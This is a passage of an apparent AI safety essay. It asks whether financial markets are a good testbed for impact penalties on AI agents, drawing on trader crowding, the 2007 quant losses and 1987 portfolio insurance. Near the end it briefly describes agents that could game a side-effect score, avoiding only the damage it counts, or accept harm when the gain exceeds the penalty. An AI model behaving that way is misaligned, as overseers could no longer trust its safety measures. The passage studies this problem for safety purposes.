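An analyst who averages price changes over the days when one fund buys can make the opposite mistake. If the other 99 funds always buy on the same days, the analyst finds an impact of 20 cents for an order of only 4,000 shares. Bucci and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their data. When institutions tended to trade in the same direction, the price moved with even the smallest orders.

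Crowding matters much less if traders decide independently whether to buy or sell, because their orders then largely cancel out. According to *Order flow and price formation* (2021), institutions trade in the same direction probably mainly because their strategies are similar. Bucci and colleagues estimate a correlation of only about 0.025 between the directions of different managers' orders. If 100 traders place orders of equal size and decide independently, the typical net order is 10 times the size of a single order. A correlation of 0.025 raises that to 19 times, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 71 times.

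AI agents might be much more alike than human fund managers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think many agents will probably run on a few similar models, which would give them the same weaknesses and biases. They warn that an AI system that works as intended on its own can still contribute to significant harm as part of a network.

The events of August 2007 may be an example of such harm. Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large quantitative funds sold their positions quickly, perhaps because they needed cash. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then reduced their positions and moved prices further. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most successful funds. The overall stock market moved little on 7 and 8 August, so a designer who measured impact with a market index would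 have missed the first two days. Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records.

Limits on volume may not prevent this kind of collective selling. Before the 1987 crash, many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells automatically as prices fall. That July, the economist Hayne Leland told a US congressional committee that a sharp fall might trigger sales of $4 billion, only 3–4% of trading in stocks and derivatives. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that after a fall of about 4%, these sales would have pushed prices down by almost another 4%, which could have triggered more sales. They conclude that large orders can move prices significantly even when traders keep to 5% or 10% of daily volume.

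A limit on the agents' combined impact would deal with crowding more directly. In a market, an exchange or regulator can add up the agents' purchases and subtract their sales. It is much harder to add up the effects of the emails that thousands of agents send or the files they delete.

### What a market test can show

A market is a useful minimum test for an impact penalty because it is an unusually easy setting. A method that fails there is unlikely to succeed in harder settings. Testing in a market also takes relatively few resources. Lindner and colleagues suggest trying penalties in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. Their example is a trading agent that developers run on historical data and then test with deliberately extreme inputs.

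However, a method can fail in a market for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. A trader can't buy a large block of shares without affecting the price, whereas a robot can often walk around a vase. The pension fund's impact is hard to distinguish from noise because it is only a fifth of the stock's normal daily movement. Checking a disk is enough to tell whether an archive is missing, and the archive would almost certainly still be there if the agent had done nothing. Other traders also adapt to an agent, and Bonart argues that the law of impact itself can change with the agent's policy. A file system doesn't adapt to its user in this way. A penalty that fails in a market because of noise or adaptation might still work well for an agent that manages files.

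Failures that come from the agent's incentives are more likely to carry over. An agent will make a change if the gain exceeds the penalty, whether the change affects a share price or a medical record. Failures are also more likely to carry over when they arise because a designer measures only some of the ways an agent can influence its environment.

A method's success in a market is weaker evidence about other agents than its failure would be. Wainwright and Eckersley warn of "safety by overfitting", in which a method works only in the small environments its developers built to test it. They also insist that developers not use SafeLife's side-effect score in training, because an agent could then learn to avoid the damage the score counts without becoming safer in general. The same problem arises when an agent is trained with a penalty on price impact and then passes a test of price impact.

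Developers could learn more by removing the market's advantages one at a time. Byrd's experiment did this by adding a channel that a limit on trades would not cover. Others could add an action with permanent effects, or release hundreds of copies of the same agent into one market, and see which change makes the penalty fail.
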